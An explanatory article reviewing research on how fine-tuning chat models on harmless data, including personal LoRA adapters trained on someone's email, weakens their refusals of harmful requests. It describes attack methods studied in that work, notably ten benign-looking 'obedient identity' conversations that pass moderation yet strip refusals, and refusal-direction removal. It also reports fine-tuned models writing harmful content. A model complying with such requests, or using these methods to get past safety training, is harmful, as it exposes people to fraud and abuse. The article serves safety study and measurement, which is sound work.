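# How fine-tuning on one person's harmless data weakens a language model's refusals

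## Refusals, fine-tuning and personal adapters

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on new examples, and people can now do it at home with their own email. Suppose someone trains a small add-on to an openly available model on a few hundred messages they have sent, so that the model drafts replies in their style. The model used to refuse to write a message that would trick a colleague into giving up a password, but after the training it writes one, even though the emails were harmless and had nothing to do with passwords.

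Fine-tuning a chat model on one person's writing is routine. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*, built an email assistant by fine-tuning chat models of up to about 8 billion parameters on the sent mail of nine people, using between 150 and 742 messages from each. A run needed only one graphics card and usually took under an hour. Because sent emails don't come with instructions, they first had a language model write one for each email ("Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday") and then trained on the pairs. They scored the results on phrasing, knowledge of the user, general knowledge and style, but not on refusals, so it is a conjecture that this training weakened the models' refusals. The conjecture is reasonable because Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training on ordinary, harmless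 instructions made two well-known chat models give more harmful answers.

### How a model comes to refuse

To make a chat model, developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse anything. They then train it on example requests with good replies, and usually also on judgments about which of two replies is better. When a request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal. The result is an aligned model, which follows instructions but refuses some of them. For example, most aligned models apologize and decline when asked for a racist tweet, a request taken from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024).

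Developers decide which requests a model refuses, and they sometimes change that decision. On the same 440 unsafe requests, Xie and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 complied with 12% and its successor Llama-3 with 35%. Llama-2's lower rate is not evidence that it had less information about the subjects it refused to discuss.

Inside the model, refusing to answer is also different from being unable to answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their chat versions. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced parts of its internal state with those from a run on the true statement about Paris. They looked for the places where this moved the model's verdict from false towards true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these places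 in the base and chat versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Refusal can be represented as a direction in the model's internal states, roughly the average difference between its states on harmful and on harmless requests, and this direction differed between the base and chat versions.

So the later training seems to leave stored knowledge intact and change how the model handles requests to use it. That evidence comes from facts about cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish vocabulary, and extending it to instructions for making a weapon is a further inference. If that inference is sound, a model that loses its refusals already has the answers. By contrast, the developers of the models released with *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the text used for the first stage of training, so that the models would lack the knowledge. An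 hour of training on someone's email cannot add the biology that was filtered out.

A model may say "I can't help with that" both when it is unable to do a task and when it should not do it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) is named after this distinction, and there is some evidence that models represent it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal directions for 11 groups of refusals. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to one another than to the directions for refusals made because the model can't do the task. The "should not" refusals are the ones that fine-tuning puts at risk.

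### What fine-tuning rewards

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The data are $m$ examples, each with a target reply $a_i$, a user's request $u_i$ and, often, a standing instruction $s_i$ that sets the model's role. Qi and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the aligned model and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to them. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, tokens, which are words or parts of words), each given everything before it, so its negative logarithm is a sum over words. A word in a real email adds about 2.3 to this sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum.

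The objective rewards the model only for assigning high probability to the target replies. The email assistant, for example, is trained to assign high probability to what this person actually wrote, given the instruction about Joanne and Wednesday. No term in the sum concerns honesty, safety or requests that are absent from the data. If the emails include no harmful request, the model's reply to one can change in either direction without directly affecting the score. This does not explain why the reply would change for the worse, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

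### Low-rank adapters

Training could in principle alter every weight, and in that case each user would need a full copy of the model. Most personal fine-tuning avoids this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of weight matrices that multiply the vectors passing through it. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

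$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The number $r$ is the rank. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, which together hold $r(d+k)$ numbers. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8 its adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. At rank 64 it has 524,288, about 3%. (An adapter normally covers many matrices. In a model with 32 layers and two such matrices adapted in each, rank 8 comes to about 4.2 million numbers.)

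Despite these counts, an adapter can change a model's behavior substantially. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$ and can alter every entry in it. The rank limits changes in the matrix's output to at most $r$ independent directions, but the size of those changes depends on training. Because $B$ starts at zero, a model with an untrained adapter behaves exactly like the aligned model, including its refusals, so any later loss of refusals comes from training.

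The saving in storage makes it practical to keep an adapter for each person. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One shared model and a hundred adapters take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A service can keep one frozen model in memory and swap adapters as users come and go, or add $BA$ to $W$ permanently so that the model runs at its original speed.

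### What makes an adapter personal

A personal adapter is trained on one person's data and used only for that person, which excludes modules shared between users. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) separates designs in which all users share one trained module from those in which each user has their own, as in the One PEFT Per User study (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA). A shared module learns from thousands of people, so its effect on refusals may differ from that of a module trained on a single inbox. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tailoring to an individual user from tailoring to a persona, meaning a type of user, and recommends the latter when there is too little data from the individual. An adapter trained for a persona or a fictional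 character can therefore only approximate a personal one.

Much of what companies and researchers call personalization involves no training on the user's data. An assistant can receive a written profile of the user in its prompt, search the user's past messages and paste in the relevant ones (retrieval), or consult a stored memory of earlier conversations. These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and the personal text affects a reply only when it is in the prompt, whereas a loaded adapter affects every reply, including replies to requests unrelated to the user's life. The two approaches are easy to combine. Panza fine-tunes on a person's emails and also retrieves from them, so a test of the finished assistant would have to switch off one component to measure the other's effect.

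### Counting refusals

Researchers measure refusal by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculating the share it declines, called the refusal rate. Many papers report the rough opposite, as an attack success rate or a fulfillment rate. Three lists of requests appear repeatedly in work on fine-tuning.

| Set | Requests | Make-up | Original scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful instructions, all phrased as commands | Search for refusal phrases |
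| HEx-PHI | 330 | 30 for each of 11 uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies | GPT-4 as judge, scores from 1 to 5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 10 for each of 44 categories of risk | A small judge model, "fulfillment" or "refusal" |

Qi and colleagues wrote the set of requests later named HEx-PHI for their 2023 study. Xie and colleagues compiled SORRY-Bench because older lists covered topics unevenly. Across the ten lists they examined, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. A model could lose most of its refusals on self-harm with little change in its overall score on such a list.

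Scoring the replies is harder than collecting the requests. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as harmful. This misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a reply explained how to smuggle drugs onto a flight but was counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". In another, a request for propaganda linking vaccines to autism produced an article that concluded there was no link, yet the article was counted as harmful. The errors do not cancel out. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, phrase matching counted 44.55% of its answers to the 330 requests as harmful, while the GPT-4 judge gave its worst score to 31.80% of them.

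Judge models are better than phrase matching by the usual test, agreement with human labels. Xie and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance and reaches 100 when two raters always agree. Phrase matching scored 37.3, GPT-4o 78.9, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned for the job 81.0. Agreement also depends on the cutoff. The GPT-4 judge of Qi and colleagues agreed with people at a kappa of 0.54 (where 1 is perfect) on the full five-point scale, and 0.79 when they split the scale at 3 into harmful and harmless. Their headline measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of replies that score 5, so it uses a different cutoff from the one where they found the judge most reliable.

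In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measured success rate of an attack depends on the evaluator by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the evaluator. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to all 520 AdvBench requests under an attack that works through the wording of the prompt. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across eight evaluators, compared with 5.0% from a human annotator. The highest figure came from a moderation tool that flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs. With one judge on a five-point scale, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the success rate over two models' replies from 4.6% to 1.3%. These models had no extra fine-tuning, so the results show only how measurement choices affect the score. Under all eight evaluators, a second attack, which removes the refusal direction from the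 model, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher, so an effect this large was clear whichever evaluator was used.

Fine-tuning can also make refusals harder to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these replies unsafe, but they count as refusals under the SORRY-Bench definition because a single letter doesn't help with the request. An email adapter could plausibly fail in a similar way, by answering a request for malware with a note about next week's schedule, and whether that counted as a loss of safety would depend on the judge.

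Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found models giving safe answers that were not refusals, such as explaining the risks without giving usable instructions. Some developers now train models to do this. A lower refusal rate therefore does not always mean a model is more harmful. Researchers also classify partial answers differently. *Cannot or Should Not?* counts a reply that partly declines as a refusal, while SORRY-Bench counts any substantial help as fulfillment, even if the reply begins with an apology.

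All this makes it unsafe to compare percentages from different papers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They wrote about prompt-based attacks, but fine-tuning studies break the first condition just as easily, because they differ in the starting model, the requests and the definition of success. The choice of requests can even reverse a finding. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and used the same judge to score it on two sets of requests. It was safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench requests and less safe on a set drawn from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

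Details that papers often mention only in an appendix can matter as much. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the special markers that frame a user's message raised compliance in Llama-2 and Gemma models by 7 to 30 points. Results also vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model on the same harmless data five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of the SORRY-Bench requests after one run and 82% after another. Part of that difference came from randomness in generating the replies, which would also affect any single test.

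The most trustworthy figure is the difference between the same model before and after training, measured in one study with the same requests, judge and settings, and preferably with several training seeds. A nine-point gap between two personal adapters, each trained once, could be due to chance alone.

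## What harmless training data has been found to do to refusals

### The first measurements

In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested two chat models before and after fine-tuning, using the same requests and the same judge each time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let them choose only the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, training all of its weights with the officially recommended settings.

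The data came from three public collections. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct pairs 80,000 images with instructions, and developers use it to teach a language model to discuss pictures. All three are general-purpose, so they are only a substitute for one person's writing. Before training, Qi and colleagues searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a user who doesn't think about safety when assembling a dataset.

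After one epoch of fine-tuning, each model was given the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, and the GPT-4 judge scored the answers. The harmfulness rate rose in all five cases.

| Model | Training data | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
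| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A given model's starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standing instruction, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training. Training Llama-2 on Alpaca raised the number of requests it carried out from 1 in 330 to 53 in 330. The rate counts only answers that carry out the request in full, so the increase reflects more than fewer apologies. Both models still stopped short of full compliance on more than two-thirds of the requests. Deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Five epochs on 100 harmful examples raised the two models' rates to 91.8% and 80.0%.

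Fine-tuning on Alpaca also lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general ability, from 8.00 to 6.68. One would expect a drop from training a polished model on an older model's answers, so nobody would have chosen Alpaca to improve GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues say they used it as a stand-in for whatever data a real customer might have.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of changing every weight, and the harmfulness rate reached 25.2%. The learning rate and batch size were different too, so this doesn't show that adapters are worse than full training, but it does show that an adapter can weaken refusals even though the original weights are frozen. They also tested the Alpaca-trained models on AdvBench, where they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The attack success rate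 rose from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2. The same fine-tuned Llama-2 therefore looks only slightly damaged on AdvBench, although it looked badly damaged on the study's other list of requests.

### Ten examples with a purpose

In a different kind of test, Qi and colleagues wrote ten short conversations that gave the model a new identity defined by obedience, and fine-tuned models on them. The conversations contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's rate peaked at 72.1% after five epochs.

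Both models had a standing instruction describing the new identity before and after training. They still refused before training, so the instruction alone does not explain the result.

Qi and colleagues designed these ten examples as an attack that could get past moderation. Each would pass a content check, because no request is dangerous and no answer helps anyone do harm. But the answers consistently put obedience ahead of the model's own standards, and refusals depend on those standards. The figure of 87.3% is therefore evidence that a provider can't certify a dataset as safe by checking each example for harmful content. It isn't an estimate of what training on an inbox would do, because ordinary user data is harmless in purpose too. An email about next year's budget has no bearing on how an assistant should treat instructions, and its author isn't trying to change that.

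The attack may also be less effective on newer models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three of them on the identity set as one comparison. On AdvBench the average harm score, on the same scale from 1 to 5, was 1.26 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.07 for Qwen3-4B, which is close to no effect. However, their version of the set must have differed somewhat from the original, because they report that a safety classifier flagged 5% of its examples, which is impossible in a set of ten. The result would also mean little if they tested the models without the identity's standing instruction, which Qi and colleagues kept in place.

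### Some refusals weaken more than others

In all five of the ordinary-data cases, Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened more in four of HEx-PHI's 11 categories than in the others: malware, economic harm (such as gambling and payday lending), fraud and deception, and political campaigning. They suggest that developers may have included fewer examples from these categories when they trained the models to refuse, or that the text from the first stage of training may have covered the categories unevenly.

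They argue that the pattern is not random noise, because it recurs across two models and three datasets. That seems right, but all five cases used the same 30 requests per category and the same judge, so the recurrence doesn't show whether the pattern comes from a weakness in the models or a peculiarity of the requests. For instance, one of the economic-harm requests asks for a forum post promoting a betting strategy. This looks much more like everyday writing work than a request for violence does, and a small change to a model might be enough to make it treat the request that way.

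The pattern matters for personal adapters whichever explanation is right. Qi and colleagues did not test models trained on email, but if the unevenness carries over to them, such a model's refusals would be weakest for harmful requests close to its everyday work. One example is a request for a message that tricks a colleague into giving up a password, which is a form of fraud.

### Later studies that found a loss

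The closest repeat of the 2023 work is a baseline in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025). It trained all the weights of the same Llama-2 model on the same two text datasets, with the same kind of filtering, and tested the result on the HEx-PHI requests. The average harm score was 1.61 after training on Dolly, the same as Qi and colleagues reported, and 1.38 after training on Alpaca, compared with their 1.79. Measured from the untouched model's 2023 score of 1.05, the increase matched the original for Dolly and was a little under half the original for Alpaca.

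Llama-2 also refused fewer harmful requests after training on technical material. *SafeCOMM* (2025) fine-tuned chat models on telecommunications data, as a company might. In the worst case, Llama-2's harmfulness on HEx-PHI rose from 2.0% to 20.1%, close to the 12% to 19% in the original study. On DirectHarm, another list of harmful requests, it rose from 5.0% to 36.7%. Newer models were affected too. On harmful requests about telecommunications, harmfulness after training reached 28% for Llama-2, 26% for Qwen-2 and 22% for Llama-3.1.

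Fraser and colleagues provide the best check against chance results because they trained each combination of model and data five times. They used the filtered Alpaca and Dolly files from the 2023 study, cut to 14,624 examples each, and trained adapters on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs. In every combination, the models fulfilled substantially more of the SORRY-Bench requests than before. Training on Dolly also raised the average toxicity of Mistral's responses to the hate-speech requests it answered, while the toxicity of the Llama model's responses changed much less.

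Larger models can also lose refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports fine-tuning three models on Dolly for one epoch and scoring them with StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure that takes into account how useful a harmful answer is. Scores rose substantially from those of the untouched models, to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. The adapters were large (rank 128) and the learning rate was five times what Qi and colleagues used for LoRA on Alpaca, so this was heavy fine-tuning.

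Narrower tasks have produced the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found higher attack success rates in Llama-2 and Mistral after training on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of short texts, and on code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same loss in models that take sound as input.

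### Later studies that found little or no loss

Two studies from 2026, however, trained current small models on ordinary data and found very little effect on refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran the more thorough one, which shares three authors with the five-seed experiments. They trained adapters on four models for up to five epochs, then picked the version that did best on its training task, as a sensible user would. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers to 1,840 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage it marked as unsafe.

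| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

The two very high numbers in the last row are largely misleading because they come from the models that replied to everything with a single letter. Apart from those two, the biggest rise was in the smallest model, from 9.4% to 17.1%. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended within three percentage points of where they started. Qwen3-4B, which was by far the least safe at the start, became safer in three of the four cases.

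In the other study, Wang and colleagues investigated specially altered data and used unaltered data as a control. For the control, they trained three models with LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. After 300 training steps (a little over one epoch), the models' average harm scores on AdvBench were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00, where 1 is a clear refusal. The attack success rate was 3% after training on 1,000 mathematics problems and 2% after training on 1,000 summaries from SAMSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. SAMSum is the closest to personal messages of any dataset in these experiments, although its target replies are summaries of conversations rather than anyone's own messages.

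Commercial services have changed as well. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the finished model became available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. The result is hard to interpret because outsiders can't separate the effect of the training from that of any safeguards. However, when the fine-tuned model did answer hate-speech requests, it sometimes produced threats and insults of a kind that the original model had not.

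### How far the 2023 figures still hold

The Llama-2 figures hold up fairly well. Other researchers have found the same effect in that model using the same data, and once using very different data. The effects they found were between half and roughly the full size of the original. The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures describe OpenAI's service as it was in 2023, and the one later test of that service conflicts with them. They are still a useful warning to someone who trains an open model at home, where no provider checks the result.

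The 2023 percentages no longer predict what happens to newer open models. Findings for these models range from no measurable change to a serious loss of refusals, sometimes for the same model and the same data. *RefusalGuard* found substantial damage in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a rise of less than two points. Developers may have made refusals sturdier since Llama-2, but a general improvement can't explain why results for the same model disagree.

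Some of these findings seem to disagree only because the tests differ in sensitivity. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary Alpaca data for four epochs and, by searching for refusal phrases, measured an attack success rate of 4% on AdvBench. In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 5.2%, for Llama-2 with the same requests and the same kind of scoring, even though that model's harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI had risen from 0.3% to 16.1%. A model can keep refusing AdvBench's blunt commands after it has started to comply with other harmful requests. But Wang and colleagues also used two broader sets of requests, where the average scores were between 1.08 and 1.69, which they describe as close to the models' starting behavior.

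Results also depend on how answers are judged. Fraser and colleagues counted requests fulfilled, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted unsafe answers. These measures can move in opposite directions. In the smallest Llama model, the share of unsafe answers often fell between the first and fifth epochs of training on Alpaca, while the share of requests fulfilled rose overall. A model that has stopped refusing but gives feeble answers will look less safe when measured by requests fulfilled than by unsafe answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that estimates of harmful compliance depend strongly on the judge when an answer is borderline.

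Two people with the same model and data could also reach opposite conclusions about safety just by stopping training at different times. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first and second epochs and recovered later. They reported the version with the best task accuracy, which was usually a late one. Qi and colleagues reported their main results after a single epoch, when the newer models also tended to look less safe. Timing can't fully explain the difference, though, because Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery over five epochs.

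Studies do not always make clear which model they started from. Fraser and colleagues call their two models instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they trained those, some of the increase comes from a model learning to answer requests at all, rather than from an aligned model losing its refusals. The Llama-2 link in *Unforgotten Safety* also leads to a base version. If that study used it, any refusals the model lost must have come from safety training the researchers added, which may be weaker than Meta's.

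The reason for running an experiment can affect its settings. *RefusalGuard* and *Unforgotten Safety* both propose remedies, so they needed a baseline in which fine-tuning weakened refusals. Wang and colleagues used specially altered data, which looks most dangerous when ordinary data has no effect. This doesn't imply bad faith. Researchers have to choose a learning rate, a number of steps and a list of requests, and it is natural to keep settings that produce a clear contrast. The two Canadian studies are therefore more informative than most, because neither was promoting a remedy or an attack, and between them they found both a large effect and hardly any.

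Some of the variation may come from the data itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists explanations that earlier researchers have proposed for the loss, including that a small number of unusual examples causes most of it. If so, a random thousand examples could easily contain too few of them to matter, while all 50,000 would contain plenty. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples. Each user of the Panza email assistant had even fewer emails, so their datasets were much closer in size to those in the experiments that found almost no loss than to the one in the experiment that started this research. This is the best reason in these studies for thinking that a model with a personal adapter might keep most of its refusals.

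There is also reason to think that training on a folder of sent mail would weaken refusals. Like the filtered Alpaca data on which models did lose refusals, it contains no examples of an assistant turning down a dangerous request. Qi and colleagues removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca before training, and Fraser and colleagues reused their filtered files. Wang and colleagues seem to have filtered such examples out of their altered data but not out of the ordinary Alpaca data in their control. At the rate found in the original dataset, about 37 of their 1,000 control examples would have been safety-related, and including even a few such examples reduces the loss of refusals. This can't explain the null results on school mathematics, where there were no such examples to remove.

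## Why training on harmless examples weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed several causes for the weakened refusals, and the evidence doesn't yet single one out. Most of the proposals are compatible, because some address how training on ordinary requests affects responses to harmful ones, and others address why refusals are so easily weakened. The experiments below mainly used Alpaca, Dolly and school mathematics, and none used one person's data. The closest substitute for private messages is again SAMSum.

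### What one example does to a refusal

At each position in a reply, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, known as a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the training reply has token $y$ at that position, the loss there is $-\log p_y$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v = y \\ p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

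Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the target token's logit rises and every other token's logit falls in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that token.

Suppose a training example asks for an email to Joanne about a meeting, and the reply begins "Hi". The model already gives "Hi" a probability of 0.5. The request is harmless, so the model gives "Sorry", the start of a refusal, a probability of only 0.001. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the logit of "Hi" by 0.5 and lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 0.001. The decreases across all the alternatives add up to 0.5, so "Sorry" receives 0.2% of the total.

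Now suppose the instruction is to tell a colleague to kill a frozen process on the server, and the model misreads it and gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4. The same step lowers the refusal's logit by 0.4, which is 80% of the total decrease across tokens and 400 times as much as before. If a single other token has the remaining 0.1, the probability of refusing falls from 0.4 to about 0.23.

Training on a reply strongly discourages refusal only when the model was inclined to refuse the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless prompts it would have refused can also make it answer harmful ones. But this can't easily explain why ordinary data weakens refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues gave chat models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and found that the models typically answered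 them. Training on Alpaca has nevertheless weakened refusals, so the effect must somehow spread from requests the model already answered to requests it used to refuse.

### How the effect reaches other requests

The model uses the same weights for every request. Take one layer with weight matrix $W$, which turns an input vector $x$ into $Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient on $W$ is then $g x^\top$, and a training step of size $\eta$ changes the layer's output on a different input $x'$ by

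$$-\eta\, g\,(x^\top x')$$

The harmful request's internal state moves in the same direction as the email request's, by an amount that depends on how similar the two inputs are. A LoRA adapter's first update has the same form, with $Ax$ and $Ax'$ in place of $x$ and $x'$. The inputs are usually somewhat similar because both requests are instructions in the same chat format and both call for the start of a reply. Training that makes "Hi" more likely after a request for an email probably also makes it a little more likely after a request for malware.

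Some spillover is therefore to be expected. The formula doesn't say that it will be large, or that it will count against refusals.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they train on new data that includes no examples of those tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Language models could plausibly forget how to refuse in this way, because they learn it late in training and from far less text than they learn language from.

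Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found signs that fine-tuning moves aligned models back towards the base model. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen by the size of each example's gradient before training. The gradient tends to be large when the model assigns the target reply a low probability. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench.

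| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Middling gradients | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Random | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 18.4% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also brought both models' predictions closer to those of their base versions. Llama's distance from its base model (measured as KL divergence) was 0.51, compared with 0.68 after training on middling examples. But Llama was still much closer to the aligned model, at a distance of 0.14.

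*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that fine-tuning harms refusals more than other recently learned skills, whereas ordinary forgetting should harm them about equally. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the share of HEx-PHI requests that received an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

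General knowledge is a poor comparison because the model learned it early and from a vast amount of text. The study also tested skills it had just trained into the models, but most of these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama, for example, scored 92.6% on science questions before the extra science training and 90.9% after it, so it had gained nothing that it could then lose. The fairest test is Qwen2.5-7B on questions about news articles. Training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it to 37.9, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. A version of the same model trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples went from 0% unsafe answers to 67.5%. This suggests that refusals are unusually fragile, but it is only one comparison, and the two results are measured on very different scales.

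These training runs also seem to have changed the weights a lot, since 100 examples were enough to lower a general exam score by 14 points. When the same study trained a LoRA adapter on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's MMLU score hardly changed and its rate of unsafe answers fell to 2.4%, below the starting rate. Much of the evidence about causes comes from full fine-tuning, and personal adapters may not affect a model in the same way.

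*When Safety Routing Breaks* also questions whether "forgetting" is the right word. It proposes that the model still detects harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Some of the evidence is persuasive. When the researchers decoded the fine-tuned model's internal state layer by layer, the score for refusal words still rose, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

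Other parts of the case are less convincing. Copying the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model computes its next token directly from that state, so the figure would be close to 100% wherever the damage was. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama, which the study takes as a sign that the safety representations had survived. However, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in base models, which have had no safety training. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the harmfulness rate of the Llama-2 base model from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model trained on enough text can predict how such a sentence continues.

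### Overlap with the weights that matter for refusing

Another proposal is that ordinary training disturbs the particular weights on which refusals depend. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, a proposal for a safer kind of adapter, gave a short proof that some overlap is hard to avoid. Let $W_S$ be the safety-relevant part of a layer's weights, $X$ the layer's inputs on harmless training prompts, and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient on the weight update is then $GX^\top$. Their Proposition 1 states that if $\|W_S X\|_F > \gamma$, then

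$$\left\| W_S \,(G X^\top)^\top \right\|_F > \gamma\, \sigma_{\min}(G)$$

$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is a matrix's smallest singular value, roughly the least it can stretch a vector. The main assumption is that the safety-relevant weights also respond to harmless prompts, and Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments to support it. The inequality then follows because the matrix on the left equals $(W_S X)\,G^\top$, and multiplying by $G^\top$ gives a matrix at least $\sigma_{\min}(G)$ times the size of $W_S X$.

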